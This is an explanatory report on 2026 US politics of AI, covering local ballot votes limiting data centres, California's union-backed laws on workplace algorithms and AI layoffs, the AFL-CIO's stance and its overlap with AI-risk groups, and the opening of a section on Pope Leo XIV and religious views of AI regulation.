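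Mamo noted that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. Shapiro went on to win his election, while Abbott lost his.

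## Local votes on data centres

On the day Democrats won both chambers of Congress, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. Supporters of limits won 40 of them. These results are easier to interpret than the races for Congress because most of the measures concerned data centres and little else.

### What the measures did

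Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, classified the local ballot measures on data centres for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them. They rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed data centres, and one that would have tightened the rules.

| Kind of measure | Number | Where | Result |
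|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter-approval rule | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
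| Advisory question supporting them | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning of land for a project | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Other permission for a site or project | 2 | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
| Stricter review of large projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

A full ban keeps every data centre out of a town, while a partial ban usually applies only to large ones. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally, reports that many of the bans set the threshold at 25 megawatts of electricity demand. Moratoriums typically give officials a few months to write permanent rules. Advisory questions let residents express their views to officials, but the results are not binding.

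The wording of the questions can't explain the results. Montminy found that a yes vote meant limits on data centres in 28 of the measures and favoured data centres in the other 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13. Neither a tendency to vote yes nor a habit of voting no when unsure would have produced that pattern.

Some news reports overstated a measure's effect. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that residents of Ashville had voted to block a campus already under construction. Bonatesta describes a narrower vote on whether to uphold a resolution that guided the village's negotiations with the developer. Voters rejected the resolution, but that may not stop construction.

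### How Grove City's rule works

Grove City, in central Ohio, will now hold a city-wide vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Exceeding any one threshold is enough, so a 30-acre data centre that drew 100 megawatts would need a vote even if it used hardly any water. Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and a large AI site uses far more.

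Residents of Grove City proposed Issue 28 because the company Headwaters wanted to build at least six warehouses of servers in the city. Before the vote, Geniusz (2026) reported in *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development* that opponents argued the rule could hurt growth unrelated to data centres. They had in mind cases like a 60-acre warehouse park, which would also exceed the rule's land threshold, though it needs little power.

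A voter-approval rule moves the decision on a data centre from the council to the residents, without banning any project itself. This gives a developer a reason to offer residents something, such as lower noise or a payment to the schools. The developer may also spend a lot on plans before finding out whether the project can go ahead. The rule in Janesville uses a cost threshold of $450 million, and the data centre that prompted it would cost $8 billion.

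### Earlier votes, December votes and the exceptions

Voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year and favoured limits every time. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval before the city creates large tax districts, which use a project's future property taxes to pay for its roads and pipes. In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, passed a permanent ban on data centres. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) describes the ban as the first in California. Even before the vote, the lobbying firm MultiState had reported that the proposal was discouraging construction there.

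Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, was the exception in November, when voters rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large project. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres. Residents who had proposed the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

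On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The bonds were split between two measures. Counting both, the side that wanted limits has won 46 of the 49 votes held so far this year. Two more votes are due. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium, and on 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

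In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had begun and the vote was not directly about whether to allow it. Residents may see less point in voting for limits on a project that is being built anyway. But that can't be the whole explanation, because voters in Ashville sided against the developer while a campus was under construction there.

Most of the published vote shares are lopsided:

| Place | Question | Share for limits | Source |
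|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | Financial guarantee | Over 87% | Rogelberg |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings | About 80% | Rogelberg |
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban on large sites | 80% | Rogelberg |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban | About 67% | The Highland County Press |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voter approval for large tax districts | 66% | Ballotpedia |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Stricter review | 24% | Greenwood |

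### How a local group forms

Many groups form because residents hear about a project late. In Harwood, the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, a software developer who lives there, says residents learned of the plan only about three weeks before construction began in September. In *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says he was not allowed to speak at a council meeting. He and other worried residents then founded Voices of Harwood, and by January they had drafted a change to the town's charter. *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026) reports that opposition in Clarksville began only when developers started clearing trees.

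Public hearings often bring opponents of a data centre together. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. Understanding AI reports that more than a hundred spoke against a billion-dollar data centre and that the meeting ran past 2 a.m. One organiser said the crowd included goths in black and "grandmas with walkers". The township passed a six-month moratorium that November, and the developer later withdrew.

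Groups that want a public vote have to collect signatures. In Janesville, the clerk accepted 3,927 signatures from a group called No Janesville Data Center, 12 more than the 3,915 required for a vote (Ballotpedia News, *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative*, 2026).

Groups also copy one another. Nine Ohio communities passed measures modelled on a proposed statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The statewide campaign missed its July deadline for 413,487 signatures and is now aiming for November 2027, but small towns could adopt the proposal's text without paying a lawyer to write a law.

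### Which objections hold up

Electricity bills are a reasonable worry, though a data centre does not always raise them. Suppose a power company spends $100 million a year on its network and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so the network adds 10 cents to the price of each. A data centre then doubles sales. If the new lines and substations cost $60 million a year, the network charge falls to 8 cents and everyone benefits. If they cost $140 million, it rises to 12 cents and households pay part of the data centre's costs. Regulators can prevent this by setting a separate rate for the data centre. Understanding AI found that power companies sometimes pass such costs on to all customers. Microsoft and other large data centre operators have promised not to shift their costs onto others, but many voters don't believe them.

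Water is the most common reason given in press reports of local opposition, according to the news site Heatmap, and almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned it. Understanding AI calls the worry greatly exaggerated because data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure. That is a good answer to the claim that AI is draining the country's water, but the effect on a particular town depends on its size. A site that used Grove City's limit of 500,000 gallons a day would need about as much water as 1,700 homes. That is more than half of household demand in a town of 7,000 people, but a very small share in a large city.

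A data centre's water use also depends heavily on its cooling system. Some data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, while others recirculate the same water and use more electricity. Residents who ask how much water a proposed site will use, and where it will come from, therefore have a stronger case than those who assume all data centres use a lot.

Noise depends on the site as well. Swartz worried about noise at an elementary school within about a mile of the Harwood campus. The campus was not yet fully running, so nobody could check whether he was right. A council can write a noise limit into the permit. In Perry, the measure required developers to accept noise limits before they could receive local tax breaks, according to Rogelberg.

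The objection to tax breaks is more basic, because tax revenue is the main thing a data centre offers a town. Clarksville will lease the project to the companies and accept agreed payments in place of ordinary taxes, so whether the deal is good for the town depends on the size of those payments. Perry's measure requires developers who take tax incentives to buy a bond, which works like insurance if the promised revenue doesn't arrive.

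The complaint about secrecy is easy to verify because newspapers have documented the agreements that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital told Rogelberg that the company goes "well above and beyond" the public meetings the law requires. These accounts can both be accurate if the company held its meetings after the important decisions were made. A company has some reason to keep its plans secret early on, because land prices rise once sellers know who is buying, but that reason no longer applies once it owns the site.

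Other objections are about what people value, so evidence can't settle them. Near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, a company proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant on 46 acres, with a data centre on the 100 acres next to it. A farmer may think this land should be used to grow food, however much the project would pay. One speaker in Howell Township said a data centre would destroy the area's rural nature.

### The case for building

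Supporters say data centres bring growth and tax revenue to regions that have had little of either (Fortune, 2025). Companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure in Ohio by 2030. Building work on that scale employs many people for several years, so building unions often back the projects. Phillips said Applied Digital had chosen Harwood for its cool climate, access to energy and "pro-business landscape". Even Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the webinar Mills covered that a national ban would be a mistake because parts of the country are looking for economic development.

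Jobs are a weaker argument for a data centre once it is built. Participants in Brent Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and said that "nobody actually works" in them. Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to watch them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who was on a panel with Buchanan, warned against dismissing local objections as irrational, although he thought wider worries about AI affected how people saw the buildings.

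Data centres also run services that almost everyone uses, including people who vote against having one nearby. If a town refuses a data centre, its residents can still use a chatbot that runs somewhere else. Each town might therefore prefer that another town put up with the noise and power lines, even if every town would be worse off with no data centres. Economists usually suggest paying the town that accepts the burden, and a vote gives residents more power to demand a good price.

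### Polls on data centres nearby

In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. A poll that December for the progressive project Navigator found 36 per cent in favour of one in their community, 32 per cent against and 32 per cent unsure. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that most people had heard little or nothing about the subject. By May 2026, about 70 per cent told Gallup that they opposed building a data centre in their area.

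These polls asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how much opinion changed. But opposition also grew quickly in 2026 in the Annenberg surveys, which asked the same people the same question. Many people probably formed a view only when data centres became news.

Russell and colleagues also tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres to create jobs and compete with China. The first, to build them in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their share, had a net score of +44. The second, to slow or stop construction, scored only +4.

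Local ballots seldom offered voters the first option, building with conditions, and most asked them to accept either a project or a ban. Perry's measure came closest to that option and won the largest vote share in the table above. But Harwood's measure also imposed conditions without a ban, and it lost badly. The December poll is also a year old, and people who have since turned against data centres may now want to stop them.

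### Towns that vote are not typical towns

Measures reach the ballot where somebody objects to a project, and a town that is content with its data centre has no reason to hold a vote. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found that citizens' petitions had produced 31 of the 38 measures scheduled by September. The 40 victories therefore don't mean that 98 per cent of American towns would reject a data centre.

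The 41 results are also not independent of each other, so counting them as 41 separate judgements overstates the evidence. Twenty-one came from Ohio, and four of those concerned one project in Wilmington.

Counts of local votes on data centres leave out towns where a petition never led to a vote, including some where opponents would have won and some where they would have lost. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several. In Joplin, Missouri, where opposition was less organised, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Mason, Michigan, where opposition was stronger, the council repealed the ordinance that a petition had challenged, so opponents won without a public vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not vote on tax incentives.

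Gallup's poll was not limited to places with a dispute, so it gives a rough way to judge how much this matters. If opposition averages 70 per cent across all towns and follows a bell curve, with about two-thirds of towns within 10 points of the average, around 98 per cent of towns would have a majority against. That is close to the 40 out of 41 that actually did. The results could therefore have come from ordinary towns, where on average 30 per cent of voters are not opposed.

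That calculation assumes a particular spread and assumes that people would vote the way they answered a pollster. An actual project comes with a company, a site and an offer of money, and any of these could change minds in either direction. A better test would have a random sample of towns vote on the same proposal, perhaps through advisory questions that a state puts on every ballot.

### Georgia and Maine

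In November 2025, Democrats won seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time in over 20 years. They had promised to lower bills. The election was statewide and no petition triggered it, so it avoids the selection problem of the local measures.

Georgia's vote is good evidence that electricity prices can decide an election, but weaker evidence that voters blamed data centres for those prices. Voters were choosing between candidates and may have had many reasons for their choice. Bills had also risen to pay for two new nuclear reactors, and Democrats did well elsewhere that night. Fortune noted that there were no exit polls to show whether voters had data centres in mind.

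Maine came closest to a statewide halt. In April 2026 the legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that wanted the investment. Unlike a local ban, a state ban also stops towns that would welcome a data centre. After the veto, several Maine towns acted on their own, and voters in three of them approved moratoriums in November.

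No state held a statewide vote on data centres in 2026. Ohio campaigners could get a measure on the ballot next year, and a Massachusetts proposal that would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data centre could follow in 2028.

### Officials who lost their seats

National surveys find that AI decides very few votes, but a single data centre can decide a local election. Piqua's voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a Meta project. In April, Festus, Missouri, voted out every council member who was up for election, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that Festus is in a strongly Republican county.

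In the same week, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Violence like this is rare, but officials elsewhere will have heard of it.

Local officials are more exposed to voters than members of Congress are because they deal with few subjects and a few hundred votes can remove them. Ohio's councils and townships had adopted over 125 moratoriums by September, before most of these votes, which means many of them acted without waiting for a ballot.

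### Whether local bans change AI

Local bans often stop a particular project. Heatmap counted more than 25 data centres, worth over $50 billion in total, that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Developers cancelled about 40 per cent of the projects that met opposition. Some developers may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of power or money.

Some projects move elsewhere, as when a developer withdrew from Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar project in Stokes County, about a hundred miles north. In Trenton, organisers hope the ban will keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, but it probably won't affect a four-building one already under construction nearby. Companies can also build abroad, as OpenAI is doing in the United Arab Emirates. Many of the factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres face almost no opposition.

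None of the 3 November ballot measures required safety tests, limited what chatbots may say to children or protected jobs. Moving a data centre elsewhere does not change how a company tests its models or make those models safer.

If enough places refused data centres, AI development could slow down, because only a limited number of sites have the power that large data centres need. Developers would have to wait longer or pay more, and smaller companies might drop out first. To measure the slowdown, a researcher would need to know how much computing power companies would have built without the opposition. Counting cancelled projects isn't enough, because many have replacements.

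### How the AI-risk community has responded

Local opposition to data centres has brought large numbers of ordinary people to meetings, which AI-risk campaigners have not managed to do. The larger the turnout, the more attractive these opponents look as allies. The Transformer essay that called for a broader AI safety movement recommended that AI-risk groups support people who are angry about data centres. At the San Francisco protest in March, organisers told the crowd with some excitement that Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt data-centre construction, was on their side.

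Data centres also matter to people who fear that AI will escape human control, because developers need enormous computing power to train the most advanced models. A government that wanted to pause AI could inspect or close a building much more easily than it could police software. But campaigners for a pause would want national control over the largest sites, while most residents only want the site near them to go away. Residents who succeed may lose interest in the rest of AI policy.

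Others in the AI-risk community hesitate because they think the movement's favourite argument, about water, is largely wrong, and repeating it could damage their reputation for expertise. They could work with local groups without repeating it, for example by helping residents find out who will pay for new power lines or by asking for public information about what a data centre is for. Some residents already bring up AI's long-term dangers unprompted.

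## Trade unions on job loss, workplace AI and data-centre construction

Many of the data centres that residents vote against would provide work for electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers. Most of their unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a national federation of 65 unions. The federation also includes unions of actors, nurses and call-centre staff, who fear that the AI running in those data centres will replace them. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, notes that many unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite the predicted job losses. The unions that want strict rules also differ on which rules they want. A truck driver may want the law to require a human driver, while an actor wants payment when a studio copies her face.

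### The No Robo Bosses bill

California's unions have focused much of their effort on software that manages people. This software can score a packer's speed, rank job applicants or send a hotel cleaner from room to room. State senator Jerry McNerney counted more than 550 "bossware" products on the market, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that "bosses should have souls". The software also makes mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a company whose van cameras marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, so the drivers lost their bonuses.

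McNerney's bill, SB 7, became known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It passed in September 2025 by 28 votes to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) would have required a warehouse to give its packers at least 30 days' written notice before using software to track how fast they packed boxes. The notice would have listed the decisions the software could affect, the data it would collect and the quotas it would set. The company could not have dismissed a packer solely because of a low score. If it relied mainly on the score to dismiss her, a human reviewer would have had to check it and gather any other relevant information, such as her supervisor's evaluations. The company would also have had to tell her that it had used the software, name a person she could contact and, if she asked,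 give her a copy of her data from the past 12 months. The penalty for breaking these rules would have been $500.

The bill also covered independent contractors, such as app-based drivers, and applied the same rules when a company cut off their access. A union could waive the whole law in a contract with its own protections against management by algorithm, which gave employers a reason to bargain.

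The state federation sponsored the bill with the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and warehouse workers. About 45 organisations had registered support by the time of one committee hearing, including unions of nurses, teachers, dockworkers and hotel staff. No union that mainly represents construction workers was on the list. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opponents, who included hospitals, grocers, building contractors and county governments.

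### Employers' objections

The Chamber mainly objected that the bill covered too much. It applied to any software that helped with decisions about hours or tasks, so a café with a simple scheduling program would have had to notify its staff. The Chamber argued that workers would receive so many notices that they would stop reading them. The unions replied that an employer would send one notice when it introduced a system, and others only when it disciplined or dismissed someone. This answers the objection about the number of notices, but not the objection that the bill covered software as simple as a café's scheduling program.

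Employers also objected to the cost, citing an estimate by the consultancy Encina Advisors that businesses would pay more than $1 billion a year if even a fraction of employees appealed decisions or asked for their data. At that stage the bill let workers appeal and, if they won, get their jobs back. Small firms had a good argument against this, because a restaurant with one manager would have had to hire an outsider to hear the appeal. Legislators removed the right of appeal before they passed the bill, so the estimate no longer applied. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2025) left out the billion-dollar figure and predicted that data requests would take dozens of hours of staff time.

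The Chamber argued that requiring a human to confirm a system's findings would keep employers from acting promptly on safety problems, such as a worker not wearing protective equipment. The unions answered that losing a job matters enough to justify looking at other evidence. The unions' argument is stronger, because nothing in the bill stopped a manager from telling the worker to put on a helmet at once. In its letter, the Chamber warned of a "full investigation" in every case, but under the final text the reviewer only had to look at other relevant information, "if any".

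The Chamber also wanted banks to be free to use software that predicts fraud. The unions called predicting workers' behaviour pseudo-scientific and warned that it could draw on where someone lives or how much debt they have. Legislators removed a general ban on such predictions from the bill.

Contractors were harder to agree on. The Chamber argued that a contractor's own agreement already sets the terms for ending the work. That is reasonable for a consultant who negotiates with a client, but an app driver usually has to accept the company's terms. In a letter, *Veto Request*, State Senator Choi (2025) also complained that the bill covered contractors but did not bind unions.

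### The veto and the second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for harmless tools. He also objected to a clause that would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main data for decisions, arguing that ratings can help them reward good staff. HR Dive reports that he expected the state privacy agency's rules to deal with other parts of the bill. CalChamber (2025) thanked him and offered to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

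McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The Chamber opposed that too, complaining that it undid many of the amendments to SB 7, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) called it "significantly narrower". In June, both descriptions were partly right, because McNerney had dropped the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings but brought back a ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour. Legislators removed that ban again before the final votes, which were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

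| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days | None |
| Job applicants | Employer must tell them about the software | No rule |
| Dismissal based mainly on software | A human reviews the result and any other relevant information | A human must confirm the result, or the employer cannot use it |
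| Customer ratings | Cannot be the only or main data | No limit |
| Access to data | A copy of the past 12 months | A description |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Employer must show that it complied |

The new law covers fewer people and fewer uses of software, but it is stricter about dismissal. One weakness in the text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is that the reviewer may confirm a result with the same data the software used. In the van drivers' case, a reviewer who watched the video would see another car cut in, but one who looked only at braking scores might approve the mistake. App drivers who are legally contractors have also lost the protection that SB 7 offered. The June version of SB 947 still covered them, and Uber and Lyft were among its registered opponents.

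The second bill addressed the objections in Newsom's veto message, which probably explains much of his change of mind. Politics may also have influenced him. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that he signed it weeks before the midterms, criticised Trump for the lack of a federal AI law and did not rule out running for president in 2028.

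### Layoff notices and laws for single occupations

Unions also want employers to disclose when people lose their jobs because of AI. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered another union bill, SB 951, it noted that policymakers lack reliable data on these losses. The April 2026 version of the bill would have required employers to give 90 days' notice of layoffs caused by technology and barred them from dismissing the affected workers during that time, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). Employers would also have had to report when technology disrupted their hiring. A later version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 951*, cut the notice to 60 days but gave workers a right to sue and first claim on other jobs at the company.

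Legislators removed these provisions. The law that Newsom signed, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), expands the 60-day notice that California already required before mass layoffs. Employers must state how many of the layoffs are substantially due to AI or other automation, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of technology they are using. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The Chamber opposed even this version of the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

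The figures will miss many lost jobs. Employers must give notice of layoffs only when a site with at least 75 workers lays off 50 or more within 30 days. A call centre with 200 staff could shrink by 60 in a year by not replacing people who leave, without reporting anything. Employers also decide for themselves whether AI was the cause. Some may hide it to avoid bad publicity. Others may blame AI for ordinary cost-cutting, and Mills Rodrigo writes that employers have already begun to do this. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic campaign adviser, acknowledged at the webinar Mills covered that it is hard to tell when automation has caused a layoff. A separate state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028, may fill part of the gap.

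Several unions won laws for their own occupations in the same month, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). The nurses' union sponsored a law that keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. University faculty and schoolteachers each won a law against replacing them with AI. The communications workers' union, which represents call-centre staff, sponsored a rule requiring businesses to provide a human within 15 minutes when a customer asks for one. Two further laws ban surveillance in workplace bathrooms and AI that infers workers' emotions.

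Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, calls these some of the only AI protections for workers in the country. They also favour unionised occupations. The general rules on dismissal and layoffs cover a graphic designer without a union, but no law requires her employer to keep a human designer.

### Drivers, performers and writers

The Teamsters want the law to require a trained human operator in heavy autonomous trucks. California's legislature passed such a requirement for vehicles over 10,000 pounds in 2023 and again in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times, saying state regulators already had enough power over the vehicles. Union activists have done better in some cities, and Understanding AI credits them with slowing the adoption of autonomous vehicles in places such as Boston.

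Requiring driverless trucks to have a human operator removes most of their labour savings, so the rule protects jobs as well as other road users. The safety argument is strong while companies have little experience with heavy driverless trucks. But if the trucks turn out to crash less often than human drivers, a rule that delays them will lead to more deaths. The Teamsters would then have to defend the rule as a jobs policy, which many voters might still accept.

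Hollywood's unions won protections against AI by striking in 2023. The writers' contract barred studios from using generative AI to replace writers and from forcing writers to rewrite AI-generated scripts, which generally pays less than writing an original script. Writers could use AI if the company agreed. Actors won the right to decide whether studios make digital replicas of them and to be paid when studios do. Without such a rule, a studio could scan an extra during one day's work and put her in the background of later scenes without paying her for them.

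Strikes worked partly because studios could not easily replace well-known actors or finish scripts without writers. Warehouse workers have less of this bargaining power. Contract terms also expire, in this case after three years, and bind only the companies that sign them, whereas a law can cover the others. For example, California now requires companies to label AI-generated performers, although this does not require them to hire human actors.

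### The AFL-CIO's national programme

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published its national position, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*. The AFL-CIO wants workers to have a say in AI research and development as well as in how employers use AI, with penalties strong enough to deter employers. It also wants states to keep their power to regulate, according to the Union Label and Service Trades Department. The AFL-CIO started a task force to promote state and local laws, and Gonzalez co-chairs it with the head of the Massachusetts federation.

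The federation's technology institute has worked with the Economic Policy Institute on a series of proposals for federal law. The first covers unemployment insurance. The second, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need more power to counter employers who introduce AI.

Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, told Understanding AI in spring 2026 that he doubted AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler could clearly say what she wanted from AI policy. This is a little harsh, since the federation's AI principles were already public, but they cover so much that they don't give campaigners one demand to organise around. At the federation's convention in June, union leaders called for significant regulation, and Shuler complained of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*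 (2026).

After the November election, the federation put two other causes at the top of its agenda for Congress: a higher minimum wage and the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union (Gruenberg, 2026, *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress*). The PRO Act also matters for AI because only about 6 per cent of private-sector workers belong to a union, so a strategy that relies on union contracts will reach few people unless more workers can join.

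Union leaders often cite polls of the general public. Shuler said 80 per cent of Americans want "common-sense guardrails", according to the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation*. Gallup found the same percentage in 2025, but it asked about rules for AI safety and data security, not dismissals or layoffs. The California federation also claims strong support among workers of all political views, without giving figures. Neither claim is evidence of what union members think. Mamo's conversations with young union members in Michigan provide a little evidence. Some feared taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. A poll of members would need to report results for each trade separately, because an electrician and a call-centre worker may have opposite interests.

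### The building trades

For construction unions, data centres are mainly a source of work. Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's audit commission studied them in 2024 and estimated that a typical site takes 12 to 18 months to build and employs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction, but only about 50 full-time workers once it is running.

Supporters and opponents of a project can therefore both quote accurate job figures. If an average of 800 people worked on a site for 18 months, they would do 1,200 person-years of work, which would take 50 permanent staff 24 years. A town that wants lasting jobs for its residents gains little from the construction work, especially if the builders come from elsewhere. But construction workers move from one project to the next, so an 18-month job is normal for them, and a moratorium of even six months can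 leave them without their next job.

Building-trades unions have opposed some moratoriums on data-centre construction because they see the projects as an opportunity for union labour. Axios found that the wider labour movement shares this view. Non-union builders can also win the contracts, so unions have reason to ask for a project labour agreement, which sets pay and hiring terms for everyone on a site before work begins. A town could combine such an agreement with limits on noise or water use, but not with a ban.

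The AFL-CIO can without contradiction support both union-built data centres and limits on how employers use the AI that runs in them. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data-centre construction makes it harder to hold both positions, because construction workers would lose work immediately while other unions would gain bargaining power.

### Union demands and AI-risk demands

Most union proposals regulate employers, while the AI-risk community mainly wants to regulate the few companies that develop the most advanced models. SB 947, for example, applies to a supermarket that dismisses a cashier based on a simple statistical score, even though the score poses no danger of catastrophe. A law on testing advanced models could prevent a disaster without restricting such dismissals.

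| Demand | Unions | AI-risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and human review at work | A central demand | Not a main demand |
| Layoff reporting | Sponsored California's law | Could help track AI's progress, but does not make models safer |
| Liability | Employers should pay when they misuse software | Developers should pay for catastrophic harm |
| Tests of the most advanced models | Some support, especially from performers | A central demand |
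| A pause in development | No common demand, and data-centre halts cost builders work | Some groups' main demand |

Unions and AI-risk groups have sometimes backed the same bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk from large models. Both sides also opposed federal override of state laws. The Economic Policy Institute published a statement defending state rules and urging House Democrats to give more weight to members with expertise in labour protections.

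The two sides were not opponents on SB 7, but the committee's list of registered supporters included no prominent AI-risk group. Such groups could have gained goodwill with little effort by signing on. They may also have had good reasons to stay out, since each additional cause brings more opponents, and the hospitals and county governments that fought SB 7 have no obvious reason to oppose testing advanced models.

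The two sides are more likely to disagree about the deal Leicht favours, in which states would give up powers to regulate AI in return for federal safety rules. He worries that AI-risk groups tied to unions will act like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Unions have good reason to refuse the deal, because federal tests for bioweapons or loss of control would do little to make up for states losing the power to pass workplace laws. But if federal law overrode only state rules on advanced models, laws like SB 947 would stay in force, and unions could accept the deal without giving up what they won in California.

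Legislators can also pursue both sets of demands in separate bills, which lets a union support one and ignore the other. In the session that produced SB 947, McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, also got two bills on advanced AI through the legislature (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, 2026). U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, have proposed tracking AI job losses nationally, and both unions and AI-risk researchers could use the data.

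A pause would be the hardest demand to share. It could protect some jobs by delaying more capable models, but Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating" to some people on the labour left. Construction unions would object most to a pause that stopped data-centre construction. They might accept one that limited only the training of more powerful models, though that would probably lead companies to order fewer data centres.

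## Churches and religious leaders on AI regulation

Unions defend their members' jobs and bargaining power. Many Christian and Jewish leaders also want to protect workers from AI, but their reason is a belief that everyone has equal worth, regardless of what they can do or how much better a machine can do it. The American-born Pope Leo XIV, the Southern Baptists and several evangelical allies of President Trump have all used this belief to argue for limits on AI, though they disagree about how fast AI should develop.

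### Pope Leo XIV's case

Robert Prevost of Chicago became Pope Leo XIV in May 2025 and said he had chosen the name partly because of AI. Leo XIII, pope during the Industrial Revolution, had defended fair wages and workers' associations in an 1891 letter, *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV dated his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") is about how to protect people in an age of AI.

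In Catholic teaching, God made every person in his own image, so nobody can earn or lose human worth. Work matters because it lets people support their families and contribute to a community. If a company replaced a bookkeeper with software and kept paying her, a priest could say she had lost a way of being useful to other people, while an economist might say she had lost nothing.

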